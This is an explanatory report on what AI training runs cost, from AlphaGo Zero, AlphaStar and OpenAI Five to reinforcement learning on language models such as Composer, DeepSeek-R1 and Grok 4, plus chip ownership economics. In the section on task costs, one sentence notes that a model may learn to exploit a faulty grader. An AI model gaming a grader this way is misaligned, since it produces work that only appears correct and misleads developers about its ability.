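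Epoch AI's 2023 study implies a still lower cost. The most expensive system it covers is Minerva, a language model Google trained in 2022, at $3.27 million, so by the study's method AlphaGo Zero must have cost less. The study uses the general trend in GPU prices to estimate how much hardware a developer would have to buy, and spreads the purchase price over two years. It leaves out energy, the rest of the server and a cloud provider's profit. Its estimates are consistent with a rental bill two or three times as high, but not with one of $35 million.

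### AlphaZero

DeepMind reported that training AlphaZero, using 5,000 TPUs for self-play, took 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi and 34 for Go.

| Game | Games played | Chip-hours for self-play | Cost at $6.50 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 45,000 | $0.29 million |
| Shogi | 24 million | 60,000 | $0.39 million |
| Go | 21 million | 170,000 | $1.11 million |
| Total | 89 million | 275,000 | $1.79 million |

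The 64 newer TPUs that updated the network add 3,520 TPU-hours, which would cost only about $23,000 even if each TPU was a whole board.

Here, $6.50 is a reasonable hourly price for each first-generation chip, although that rate covered a board of four second-generation chips. A first-generation chip ran about one search at a time, and a renter would have needed roughly one second-generation board to match it. The speed of the searches in Go shows that one newer chip could not do the work of one older chip, so using a quarter of the rate, which would give a total of $0.45 million, would be too low.

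AlphaZero's chess, shogi and Go runs would together cost $1.8 million on rented processor boards at 33% utilisation. This estimate assumes that AlphaZero's network had 20 blocks, like the one in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, and that each chip ran one search at the published speed. The chess run then took about 1.0 × 10²² FLOP, the shogi run 0.8 × 10²² and the Go run 4.2 × 10²², for a total of 6 × 10²². Each position takes less computation in chess and shogi than in Go because the boards are smaller. A comparison with OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero suggests that this method might overstate the computation by a factor of two, in which case the cost would be $0.9 million.

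AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, after four hours of training, long before the run ended. At $6.50 per TPU-hour, those four hours of self-play cost $130,000.

AlphaZero's Go run cost $1.1 million, compared with about $750,000 for AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. It took only 34 hours but used about three times as many chips. After that training, AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind did not try to repeat AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run with AlphaZero.

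### AlphaStar

AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which both players act continuously and see only part of the map. DeepMind trained a league of 12 agents, each with its own network. Three main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, learned to beat all opponents, while the other nine looked for weaknesses in them or in the league as a whole. Berner and colleagues point out that AlphaStar also used information from human games, whereas OpenAI Five learned from self-play.

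DeepMind reported that each agent used 32 third-generation TPUs for 44 days:

12 agents × 32 TPUs × 44 days × 24 hours = 405,504 TPU-hours

How much that costs depends on whether "TPU" means a single chip or a board of four. DeepMind used it for a chip in the AlphaGo Zero paper, which describes a machine with four TPUs, but Google's price list used "Cloud TPU" for a board. A third-generation board has a peak speed of 420 trillion FLOP per second. The table uses the 2018 price of a second-generation board because AI Impacts' price comparison does not cover the third generation.

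| Meaning of "TPU" | Board-hours | Cost at $6.50 per board-hour | FLOP at 33% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 101,376 | $0.66 million | 5.1 × 10²² |
| Board with four chips | 405,504 | $2.64 million | 2.0 × 10²³ |

The newer boards were more than twice as fast, so they probably cost more to rent. At $8 an hour, the bill would be between $0.8 million and $3.2 million. The price is uncertain, but by much less than the factor of four between a chip and a board.

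The word "agent" can be similarly misleading. During training, DeepMind regularly froze copies of its agents and kept them as opponents, so the league came to contain hundreds of players. The frozen copies no longer learned. DeepMind's earlier description of the project mentioned a 14-day league with 16 TPUs for each agent. Multiplying those numbers by 600 players, with boards at 50% utilisation, gives 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 12 times the higher estimate in the table, but this counts the frozen copies as if they were still training.

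Neither dollar amount includes the ordinary processors that ran StarCraft II itself. OpenAI Five shows how expensive that part of a run can be.

### OpenAI Five and the cost of running the game

OpenAI Five plays Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019, it beat the world champions, Team OG, two games to none. A match lasts about 45 minutes, and the system chooses an action roughly every eighth of a second, which makes about 20,000 decisions per match for each of its five characters. The network chooses each action from the current state of the game and its memory, without searching ahead.

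The training system ran the games on ordinary processors (CPUs). One group of GPUs evaluated the network to choose the actions, and another group, the optimisers, updated the network from the results. OpenAI rented all of this hardware from Google's cloud.

In Go, a program can work out the next position by placing a stone and removing any that it captures, so nearly all of the computation goes to evaluating positions. The rules of Dota 2 take up hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and a CPU has to run that code for every moment of every training game. By OpenAI's count, the system played the equivalent of 250 years of Dota per day. At normal speed, that would require running about 91,000 games at once. The machines ran the games at about half speed because they could then run slightly more than twice as many in parallel, so about 180,000 games were in progress at once.

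In 2018, OpenAI was training OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 system, on 256 P100 GPUs and 128,000 CPU cores. At InfoQ's price of $1.46 per hour for each P100, the GPUs cost a total of $374 an hour. The CPU cores together cost more than the GPUs if their price was above 0.3 cents per core-hour.

OpenAI could not easily train on fewer games. Berner and colleagues found that using the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the system from learning to play well at all. Learning also slowed significantly when the data came from a network only about eight versions behind the current one, a delay of a few minutes. The CPUs therefore had to supply new games as fast as the optimisers could process them. OpenAI did avoid one large expense by giving the network about 16,000 numbers describing the state of the game instead of images, since drawing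 every frame would have multiplied the computing costs.

### What OpenAI Five cost

Berner and colleagues put the compute at 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days by the time of the match against OG, or 6.7 × 10²² FLOP. This figure counts only the optimisers, which accounted for about 30% of the spending. The GPUs that chose the actions accounted for another 30%, the CPUs that ran the games 30%, and other machines 10%. A price based on the published FLOP therefore has to be divided by about 0.3 to cover the whole system.

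Between 18 May and 12 July 2019, OpenAI trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch with the final version of its code. Its GPU count is easier to work out than the main run's, because the number of optimisers varied during the main run. Each update used 983,040 steps of play, and each GPU processed 120 samples of 16 steps, which implies 512 GPUs.

- 512 GPUs × 55 days × 24 hours = 675,840 GPU-hours.
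- At $1.46 an hour, the optimisers cost $0.99 million.
- Dividing by 0.3 gives $3.3 million for the whole system.

This assumes that OpenAI used P100s and paid the list price. Nvidia's next model, the V100, cost $2.48 an hour according to TOP500, and using it would raise the total to $5.6 million. The P100 seems more likely. Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days, so each GPU performed about 5.3 trillion FLOP per second, which is 25% of a P100's peak speed but only 4% of a V100's.

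The main run used 5.1 times as much compute as Rerun. At the same efficiency, it would have needed 3.5 million optimiser GPU-hours and cost about $17 million in total. It trained for 180 days, spread over ten months because of restarts, which implies an average of about 800 optimiser GPUs. This fits OpenAI's description of a system one to three times the size of Rerun's. The run would have cost $11 million with 512 optimiser GPUs throughout, or $32 million with the peak number of 1,536.

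OpenAI used most of this compute after August 2018, when an earlier version of OpenAI Five lost at The International, the annual Dota 2 championship. OpenAI attributed its success the following April mainly to eight times more training compute. The amount of play rose by less, from about 10,000 years to 45,000. This may be partly because OpenAI enlarged the network from 44 million to 157 million parameters a few days after the championship, so each update took more compute.

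### Why the second run was so much cheaper

Rerun used a fifth as much computing power as the main run and won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. During the main run, OpenAI handled more than twenty major changes to the game, the network and the training code without starting again, using a set of techniques it called surgery. For example, it could add units to a layer without at first changing the network's behavior.

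Berner and colleagues roughly calculated that starting from scratch after each of about twenty changes would have taken 40 months instead of ten. At Rerun's price, that would have cost $66 million, though in practice OpenAI would have made fewer changes. Surgery also had a disadvantage, because the old network eventually stopped improving at a lower level than Rerun reached.

Rerun's price is the figure most comparable to the final training run costs that other developers report. The main run also includes much research, because OpenAI developed its methods while the system was training. Its 770 petaflop/s-days still leave out smaller experiments and failed attempts. Berner and colleagues advise caution with that number but do not extend the warning to Rerun.

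OpenAI also used extra compute to train faster. In smaller experiments, Berner and colleagues compared different amounts of data per update, increasing the number of machines in proportion. Eight times as much data per update, the amount used in Rerun, made learning about 2.5 times as fast, so the larger system needed roughly three times as much compute to reach the same level of play. Rerun took two months and would have taken at least five with the smaller system. The researchers measured this early in training, and the larger system's advantage seemed to grow as play improved, so the extra compute needed over a whole run may be smaller.

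### The four systems compared

OpenAI Five was probably the most expensive of the four to rent, although its published FLOP count is well below AlphaGo Zero's. It cost about eight times as much per counted FLOP, based on a count of 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. This is mainly because OpenAI Five's count covers only 30% of its spending, which raises the cost per counted FLOP by a factor of 3.3. A P100 also cost 1.9 times as much as a TPU board for the same peak speed, and it ran at 25% of that speed, compared with the 33% assumed for the TPUs.

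| System | FLOP | Rental cost at 2018 prices | Main reason for the range in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 1.6–3.3 × 10²³ | $5–10 million | Two different counts of the FLOP |
| AlphaZero, all three games | 3–6 × 10²² | $0.9–1.8 million | Possible overcount of the FLOP |
| AlphaStar, without CPUs for the game | 0.5–2.0 × 10²³ | $0.7–2.6 million | "TPU" as a chip or a board |
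| OpenAI Five, main run | 6.7 × 10²² (optimisers only) | $11–32 million | Number of GPUs over the ten months |
| OpenAI Five, Rerun | 1.3 × 10²² (optimisers only) | $3.3–5.6 million | Model of GPU |

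## What reinforcement learning costs in language models

Reinforcement learning on a language model has the same main expenses as OpenAI Five: generating attempts, running the environment, and updating the network. A mathematics problem needs almost no environment, only a checker that compares the model's answer with the correct one, while a programming task needs a working computer for every attempt. Developers also have to make or buy the tasks, an expense that self-play avoids.

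### How a model trains on programming tasks

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, describes the procedure in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Composer 2 writes and repairs software. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot model with 1.04 trillion parameters, trained it further on code and then applied reinforcement learning:

1. The system picks a task, such as a short bug report, and starts a virtual machine with a copy of the code for each attempt.
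2. The model chooses an action, for example opening a file, editing it or running a test. It reads the result before choosing the next action. A long task can take hundreds of actions.
3. A grader scores the finished work on whether the code is correct, concise and well engineered. Cursor subtracts points from attempts that use many tokens or actions.
4. The training program compares the scores of all attempts at the task and updates the parameters.
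5. The GPUs that generate rollouts load the new parameters, sometimes in the middle of an attempt.

Cursor never trained on the same task twice, so it needed a large supply of tasks. The run used GPUs in three regions and ordinary processors in four. Each of Cursor's clusters can manage hundreds of thousands of virtual machines and start more than 500 a second. Cursor does not say what these machines cost, but for OpenAI Five, the processors that ran the game accounted for 30% of the spending.

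Hard tasks need more attempts, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If the model solves a task with probability p, the chance that all G attempts fail is (1 − p)^G. At a success rate of 3%, eight attempts all fail 78% of the time. With 64 attempts the chance falls to 14%, but generating them costs eight times as much. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers, report that developers want a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

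### Waiting for the slowest rollout

Longer answers increase the share of training time spent on generation. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that generation took 91% of the time for a mathematics model and 84% for a programming model when answers were limited to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% when the limit was 32,000 or more. *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that generation took 87% of the time for Moonshot's model Kimi K2, while the update took 10% and distributing the new parameters took 3%.

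Much of the generation time produces little text. Answers in Qin and colleagues' workloads ranged from a few hundred tokens to 96,000, and in one workload the last few long answers took up nearly half of the generation time. Tool use has a similar effect. In *Heddle* (2026), the slowest attempt took more than four times as long as the median.

Adding chips at this stage has limited benefit because the model has to write each answer one token after another. The tests in *BatchGen* (2026) began with 256 rollouts on 16 GPUs, or 16 per GPU. Each time a GPU fetched the model's parameters from memory, it could use them to produce a token for many rollouts at once. By the final phase, at most one rollout remained for every two GPUs. That phase took 30% to 80% of the generation time, but spreading the remaining work over the idle GPUs shortened generation by only 5% to 10%.

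*TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much GPU time was lost in four setups where the update waits for all rollouts. In the most wasteful setup, GPUs were idle 30% of the time, lost another 10% to generating with too few rollouts at once, and lost 4% to switching between generation and training. The GPUs were fully productive 57% of the time, compared with 83% in the best setup. Fully productive means running at the best speed the researchers considered achievable, which for generation is still far below the chip's peak. At $2 per GPU-hour, a fully productive hour cost between $2.40 and $3.53.

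Developers can recover some of the loss. Jacob and colleagues' system starts training on finished rollouts while others are still running, but updates the parameters only once all are done. This made runs up to 36% faster. Attempts at the same task tend to have similar lengths, so Qin and colleagues' system generates one attempt at each task early, uses it to estimate which tasks will take longest, and starts those first. Together with other changes, this raised the number of tokens generated per second by 44% to 104%.

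Another option is to keep generating while the model changes, as Cursor does. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found that a system of this kind reached about the same final performance with much less compute than one that waits more. It worked best when updates could run up to eight steps ahead of generation. Qin and colleagues caution that training on rollouts from older versions can make the final model worse and errors harder to trace, so some developers still prefer to wait.

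### The same FLOP at lower utilisation

Idle time and slow generation both reduce utilisation. The table shows how lower utilisation raises the rental cost of the earlier example, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP at $2 per GPU-hour.

| Utilisation | GPU-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 million | $22 million |
| 10% | 28 million | $56 million |
| 5% | 56 million | $112 million |
| 1% | 281 million | $562 million |

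A law that counts FLOP would treat these four runs as equally large.

Denain and Wu give two different ranges for utilisation in reinforcement learning. They assume 5% to 20% in the main text of their article, but 1% to 10% in the appendix, where these are the 10th and 90th percentiles of a distribution with a median of about 3.2%. At 10% utilisation, near the middle of the first range, 10²⁵ FLOP costs $56 million, while at 3.2% it costs $178 million. They do not explain the difference between the ranges, so any dollar figure that outsiders derive from the FLOP of a reinforcement learning run is uncertain by at least a factor of three.

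### What environments and tasks cost

To train a model to book flights or fill in spreadsheets, a developer needs a copy of the relevant software, tasks to carry out in it and a reliable grader for each task. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, though in rare cases a complex software engineering task costs $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, while a faithful copy of a product such as the messaging program Slack can cost around $300,000. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a non-exclusive licence.

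*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies at about $20,000 each, or only $2 million per hundred, and OpenAI can reuse them for later models. Programming tasks can be cheaper still, because software can collect them from public code. Kourabi and Patel describe a project that began with 450,000 proposed code changes and kept 21,336 for which existing tests could check a solution. DeepSeek trained its model V3.2 on 24,667 programming tasks from the code-hosting site GitHub. Buying that many tasks at $200 to $2,000 each would have cost $5 million to $49 million.

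Suppliers argue that cheap tasks are a false economy. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated how much compute a developer would soon spend on a single task:

- 64 attempts × 500,000 tokens = 32 million tokens.
- At $15 per million tokens, one training run spends $480 on the task.
- If the developer uses the task in five runs, the total is $2,400.

If a task has a faulty grader, the model may learn to exploit the fault, which wastes the compute spent training on that task. Erdil and colleagues conclude that developers should spend about as much on making a task as on training with it. They work for Mechanize, which sells such tasks, and their estimate of the training cost is probably too high. It uses the $15 that xAI charged customers for text from Grok 4, which is likely more than the text cost to generate. It also uses a length of 500,000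 tokens, which was a forecast for the following year. At the 100,000 tokens they observed at the time, the cost per run falls to $96.

Reflection's figures for its model Beam suggest much cheaper rollouts. If its peak fleet of 10,496 GPUs had run for the whole four weeks, it would have used 7.1 million GPU-hours, which would cost $14 million at $2 an hour. Divided among 100 million rollouts, that is 14 cents each, compared with the $1.50 that Erdil and colleagues' price implies for a rollout of 100,000 tokens. Beam's rollouts may have been shorter, and newer GPUs cost more than $2 an hour, but the gap is about tenfold, so Beam's rollouts would probably still be cheaper after adjusting for both.

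Total spending on environments is still below spending on compute. Barber and Denain cite a report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. They compare this with OpenAI's projected $19 billion for research compute in 2026 and conclude that compute will remain by far the larger expense. But $1 billion would be about a quarter of the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on research compute in 2025.

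Figures for the suppliers cover more than environments. Mercor hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to write tasks and judge answers. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from AI model developers, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026). Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to the experts. The six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, but that estimate does not separate environments from other data.

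### DeepSeek-R1 and ScaleRL

DeepSeek published the costs of training its reasoning model R1 and an experimental version, R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning without first imitating worked examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company used 512 H800 GPUs for both.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (198 hours) | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
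| R1 (about 80 hours) | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The $294,000 does not include the cost of the base model, about $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. It also leaves out staff and DeepSeek's earlier experiments with a smaller model on A100s.

Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of the compute for pretraining. This matches the ratio of GPU-hours, with about 2.7 million used for pretraining. If DeepSeek achieved 25% utilisation in pretraining and 10% in reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning used only 1.5% as many FLOP as pretraining. R1-Zero's accuracy on the hardest problems of a mathematics benchmark still rose from about 55% to 90% during the reinforcement learning run.

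Khatri and colleagues used considerably more compute to study how such gains depend on the size of a run. Their experiments, mostly at Meta, took over 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200, a newer and faster chip than the H800. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and kept another 1,000 for testing. Each update used 16 attempts at each of 48 problems. After comparing methods in shorter runs, they combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested it in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, removing one component at a time. The largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. GB200s usually rent for more than $2 an hour, but even at that rate the study would have cost over $800,000.

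They describe the results with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R is the model's success rate after using compute C, and R₀ is the starting rate. A is the ceiling the rate approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, the model makes 91% of the possible gain with ten times C_mid and 99% with a hundred times C_mid, so the last tenfold increase in compute adds only 8% of the possible gain.

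The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run, and it closely predicted the second half. A developer can therefore stop an unpromising run early instead of paying for all of it. Methods also have different ceilings. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. According to the fitted curves, no amount of extra compute would have brought the old version to 0.61. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, notes that a larger model in the study matched the smaller one's performance using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

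### Grok 4 and Composer 1.5

xAI trained Grok 4 on a far larger scale. Epoch AI estimates that the model took 246 million H100-hours in total, which is 51 days on the 200,000 GPUs at xAI's data centre in Memphis. At about $2 an hour, that would cost $490 million to rent. Epoch AI's estimate of the amortised cost is the same. At the $3.99 an hour that Lambda charged in October 2026, the rental cost would be $980 million. The number of hours is itself uncertain, because Epoch AI derived it from vague public statements about Grok 4 and its predecessor, Grok 3.

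xAI said it used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as on Grok 3, according to The Information's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, adds that a chart in xAI's launch video suggested that reinforcement learning had reached the same amount of compute as pretraining. If the two stages used equal GPU time, reinforcement learning took 123 million H100-hours and cost about $245 million, over 800 times the stated cost of DeepSeek-R1.

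If the chart showed FLOP instead, the cost would be much higher. Half of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4 would take 700 million H100-hours at 10% utilisation and cost $1.4 billion, more than Epoch AI's estimate of the whole model's cost. However, the estimates of FLOP and GPU-hours are hard to reconcile. Together they imply an average utilisation of 57% in 16-bit arithmetic, well above the 15% to 35% that Denain and Wu assume even for pretraining. Either Grok 4 used fewer FLOP than estimated, or it took more GPU-hours, or xAI did much of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic.

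Cursor used 20 times as much reinforcement learning for its coding model Composer 1.5 as for Composer 1, starting from the same pretrained model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* states that post-training took more compute than pretraining the base model. It does not name the base model or give the number of GPU-hours, so the cost could be modest. If the base model was as cheap to pretrain as DeepSeek's, post-training could have cost a little over $5 million.

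| Model | Compute compared with pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | Khatri and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Probably under 5% | Estimate by Kourabi and Patel |
| Alibaba's Qwen models | About 5% | Estimate by Kourabi and Patel |
| Grok 4 | About 100% | Ord's reading of xAI's chart |
| Composer 1.5 | Over 100% | Cursor |

The figures for Gemini, Qwen and Composer cover all post-training, not only reinforcement learning. Kourabi and Patel, whose estimates date from January 2026, believe Google increased the share for Gemini 3.

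The best split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning probably depends on the total budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested different splits of fixed compute budgets. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. At small budgets, the model was too weak for reinforcement learning to help much. The model was tiny by current standards, so these percentages may not apply to large models.

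Leading developers have disclosed ratios of reinforcement learning compute more readily than amounts. OpenAI's o3 used over ten times as much as its predecessor o1, but OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of its published charts showing how o1 improved with more compute. Ord wrote in October 2025 that developers were reluctant to reveal how much compute they used for reinforcement learning and often kept their training curves confidential. They also did not usually publish the length of their rollouts. Without GPU-hours, or at least FLOP and utilisation, outsiders cannot calculate what these runs cost.

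### How much improvement more reinforcement learning buys

Ord argues that further large increases in reinforcement learning will be too expensive for what they achieve. One of his reasons, which he sets out in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), is that a rollout contains very little information about what the model should do differently. In pretraining, the model sees the correct next token after each prediction. This gives it at most 16 bits of information, and about 3 bits for most of the training, since it can already guess much of the text. A rollout that ends in success or failure gives at most one bit:

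Information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A pass/fail result gives the model an average of one bit of information when its success rate p is 50%, but only 0.2 bits when p is 3%, because failure is then expected. If a rollout has 10,000 tokens, the model receives at most 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than in pretraining. At a million tokens, which Ord considers plausible for tasks that take a person more than an hour, it receives at least three million times less.

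Ord acknowledges that the calculation gives only the most that a model could learn, and that a grader can provide more than one bit by awarding partial credit. He also notes that some information is more useful than other information. Whether a solution works, for example, is more useful than the exact wording of a hasty comment on the internet. R1-Zero's large gains from little compute are consistent with this last point. Ord suspects that the shortage of information mainly limits how broadly a model improves. If so, developers will have to buy new tasks and environments for each area in which they want better results.

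Ord's other argument uses OpenAI's charts for o1. On a mathematics competition, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%. Letting the model generate a hundred times as much text for each answer raised it from about 20% to 80%. Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times as much compute, which is a rounded figure. The o1 chart implies a gain of 16.5 points for each tenfold increase, so gaining 60 points would take about 4,300 times as much. The o3 chart, on which the score rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, implies about 7,400 times.

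Tenfold increases in reinforcement learning were affordable while it was a tiny part of total training compute. In Ord's example, going from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute raises the total by only 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, because 1 + 1 becomes 1 + 10. This would raise the cost of training Grok 4 from $490 million to $2.7 billion. Ord estimates more roughly that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would require a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, which no one could pay for. He expects developers to rely instead on longer answers, which cost money every time someone uses the model.

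Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin, consisting of slopes read from a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis. OpenAI also had little reason to use compute efficiently while reinforcement learning cost so little. Epoch AI notes that ScaleRL's curve rose more than twice as steeply as that of an older method. On Ord's straight-line reading, doubling the slope would reduce the required increase from 10,000-fold to 100-fold. But Khatri and colleagues worked at a much smaller scale than OpenAI, and their S-shaped curves flatten near the ceiling, where extra compute improves performance even less than Ord's straight lines suggest.

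Neither side used the scores that the *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives for Composer 1 and 1.5 on three programming benchmarks. Composer 1.5 had 20 times as much reinforcement learning as Composer 1, and the scores rose from 38.0 to 44.2, from 56.9 to 65.9 and from 40.0 to 47.9. That is about five to seven points for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, which supports Ord's view that the returns are low. Composer 2 then scored 61.3 on the first benchmark, 17 points more than Composer 1.5. Cursor had also changed the base model and added more training on code, so the result does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but it suggests that a developer can gain more by starting from a better model than by running reinforcement learning for longer.

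Epoch AI also disputes that longer answers will remain expensive. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year as models, software and chips improve. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 matched that result with about 5 million tokens, at roughly a third of the cost. If the trend continued, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, since small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

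For training budgets, the disagreement is mainly about how much extra compute better methods can replace. If returns stay as low as Ord estimates, a developer that already uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining has to multiply its budget several times for each modest gain. If methods improve as quickly as Epoch AI considers likely, the same gain becomes cheaper each year, and the developer has more reason to spend on experiments that compare methods, such as ScaleRL's runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, before committing to a run of Grok 4's size.

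## Renting chips compared with owning them

A training run usually costs a company less on its own chips than on rented ones, because rental prices include the cloud provider's profit. A developer that rents Nvidia GPUs also pays for Nvidia's profit, which is included in the price of the hardware. xAI trained Grok 4 on its own Nvidia GPUs, so it paid for Nvidia's profit but not a cloud provider's. Google avoids most of both by running chips of its own design in its own data centres.

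### The chip maker's margin

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making its products, was 74.8% in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. On average, a product that sells for $100 therefore costs Nvidia about $25 to make. Nvidia reports that data centres brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue, so the margin mostly reflects AI chips and the equipment around them.

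Google saves less than this by designing its own chips. It has to fund the design work that Nvidia pays for out of its margin, and Broadcom earns a profit on the TPUs it supplies. As production grows, Google can spread the design cost over more chips. The number of TPUs that Broadcom shipped rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But Google, like Nvidia, has to buy fast memory from other companies. Memory accounts for 63% of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

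Cottier and colleagues estimate a cost of roughly $5,000 per TPU by combining a low estimate, based on the cost of manufacturing an H100 server ($8,665 per GPU), with a high one, based on the price of a comparable Nvidia GPU. For the first four generations of TPU, the low estimates lie between $2,200 and $2,650 per chip and the high ones between $9,750 and $12,100. Both methods rely on data about Nvidia, so the gap between them mainly reflects Nvidia's margin and is weak evidence of what Google pays. The fourth generation dates from 2021, and the TPUs Google uses today may cost much more.

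### AlphaGo Zero at Google's own cost

The following estimate of what AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run cost Google is an original calculation that uses the prices and depreciation formula of Cottier and colleagues. It starts from the 5.44 million chip-hours behind the $35.4 million rental estimate and assumes the first-generation TPUs were two years old.

- A chip cost $5,463. Multiplying by 1.64 for the server and 1.23 for the network gives $11,020.
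- After two years of depreciation, it was worth $5,780.
- An hour of use cost $5,780 ÷ 8,760 × 0.322, or 21.3 cents.
- 5.44 million chip-hours cost $1.16 million.

Energy adds little to the cost. Cottier and colleagues assume that TPUs draw 43% of their rated power on average. If each chip and its share of the server were rated at 300 watts, electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would have cost about one cent per chip-hour, or $60,000 for the run.

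The rental estimate is 30 times as high as this. It uses a price of $6.50 an hour for each old chip, which was Google's price for a board with four newer ones. By the same method, a new second-generation TPU cost Google about 38 cents an hour, so a board cost it $1.50, and Google charged customers 4.3 times that. The other factor of seven comes from pricing an old chip as a new board. The board has four chips, which accounts for a factor of four, and newer chips had lost less of their value, which accounts for a factor of about 1.8.

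The chip-hour count is also about four times too high, since each training game probably used one chip rather than four. The table shows how this affects the figures for both renting and owning.

| Hardware | Hours | Google's cost | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation chips, four per game | 5.44 million chip-hours | $1.16 million | $35.4 million at the price of a board |
| First-generation chips, one per game | 1.36 million chip-hours | $0.29 million | Not available for rent |
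| Second-generation boards, one per game | 1.36 million board-hours | $2.0 million | $8.8 million |

DeepMind's run probably cost Google about $0.3 million in hardware, while an outsider would have paid roughly $5 million to $10 million. The gap is this large because the outsider would have had to rent a newer board for each game. On identical hardware, owning would have cost about a quarter as much as renting.

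The price of the chip is the largest known source of error. The run costs $0.14 million at the low estimate for a first-generation TPU ($2,650) and $0.60 million at the high estimate ($11,263). Cottier and colleagues give a wider 90% range for models trained on TPUs, which also allows for errors in the chip-hours. It runs from 0.2 to 5 times the estimate, or $60,000 to $1.4 million for this run. For second-generation boards, given the uncertainty in the chip price, Google could have charged between 2.2 and 8.4 times its own cost. Carey's guess of ten times is just above this range.

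Demis Hassabis reportedly mentioned a hardware cost of up to $35 million, which allows a rough check. If that paid for the roughly 2,000 TPUs reported for the three-day run, each cost up to $17,500, including its share of the server and network. That upper figure is 1.6 times the central estimate but within the range, and it would put Google's cost for the 40-day run at $0.46 million.

### What a one-gigawatt data centre costs

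Companies now usually describe the size of an AI data centre by its electrical power. Epoch AI estimates that a typical data centre with one gigawatt of power for its servers costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run. The estimate assumes an American hyperscaler owns it and fills it with Nvidia GB200 servers.

To add these two figures together, Epoch AI converts the initial cost into a yearly charge. The charge pays back the investment over the life of the equipment and gives investors a return on their money. It is 24% of the purchase price for servers and networks, and 13% for buildings and other facilities. The total of $8.5 billion a year implies roughly the following split:

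- Servers and networks: $24 billion × 0.24 = $5.8 billion
- Buildings and other facilities: $14 billion × 0.13 = $1.8 billion
- Running costs: $0.9 billion

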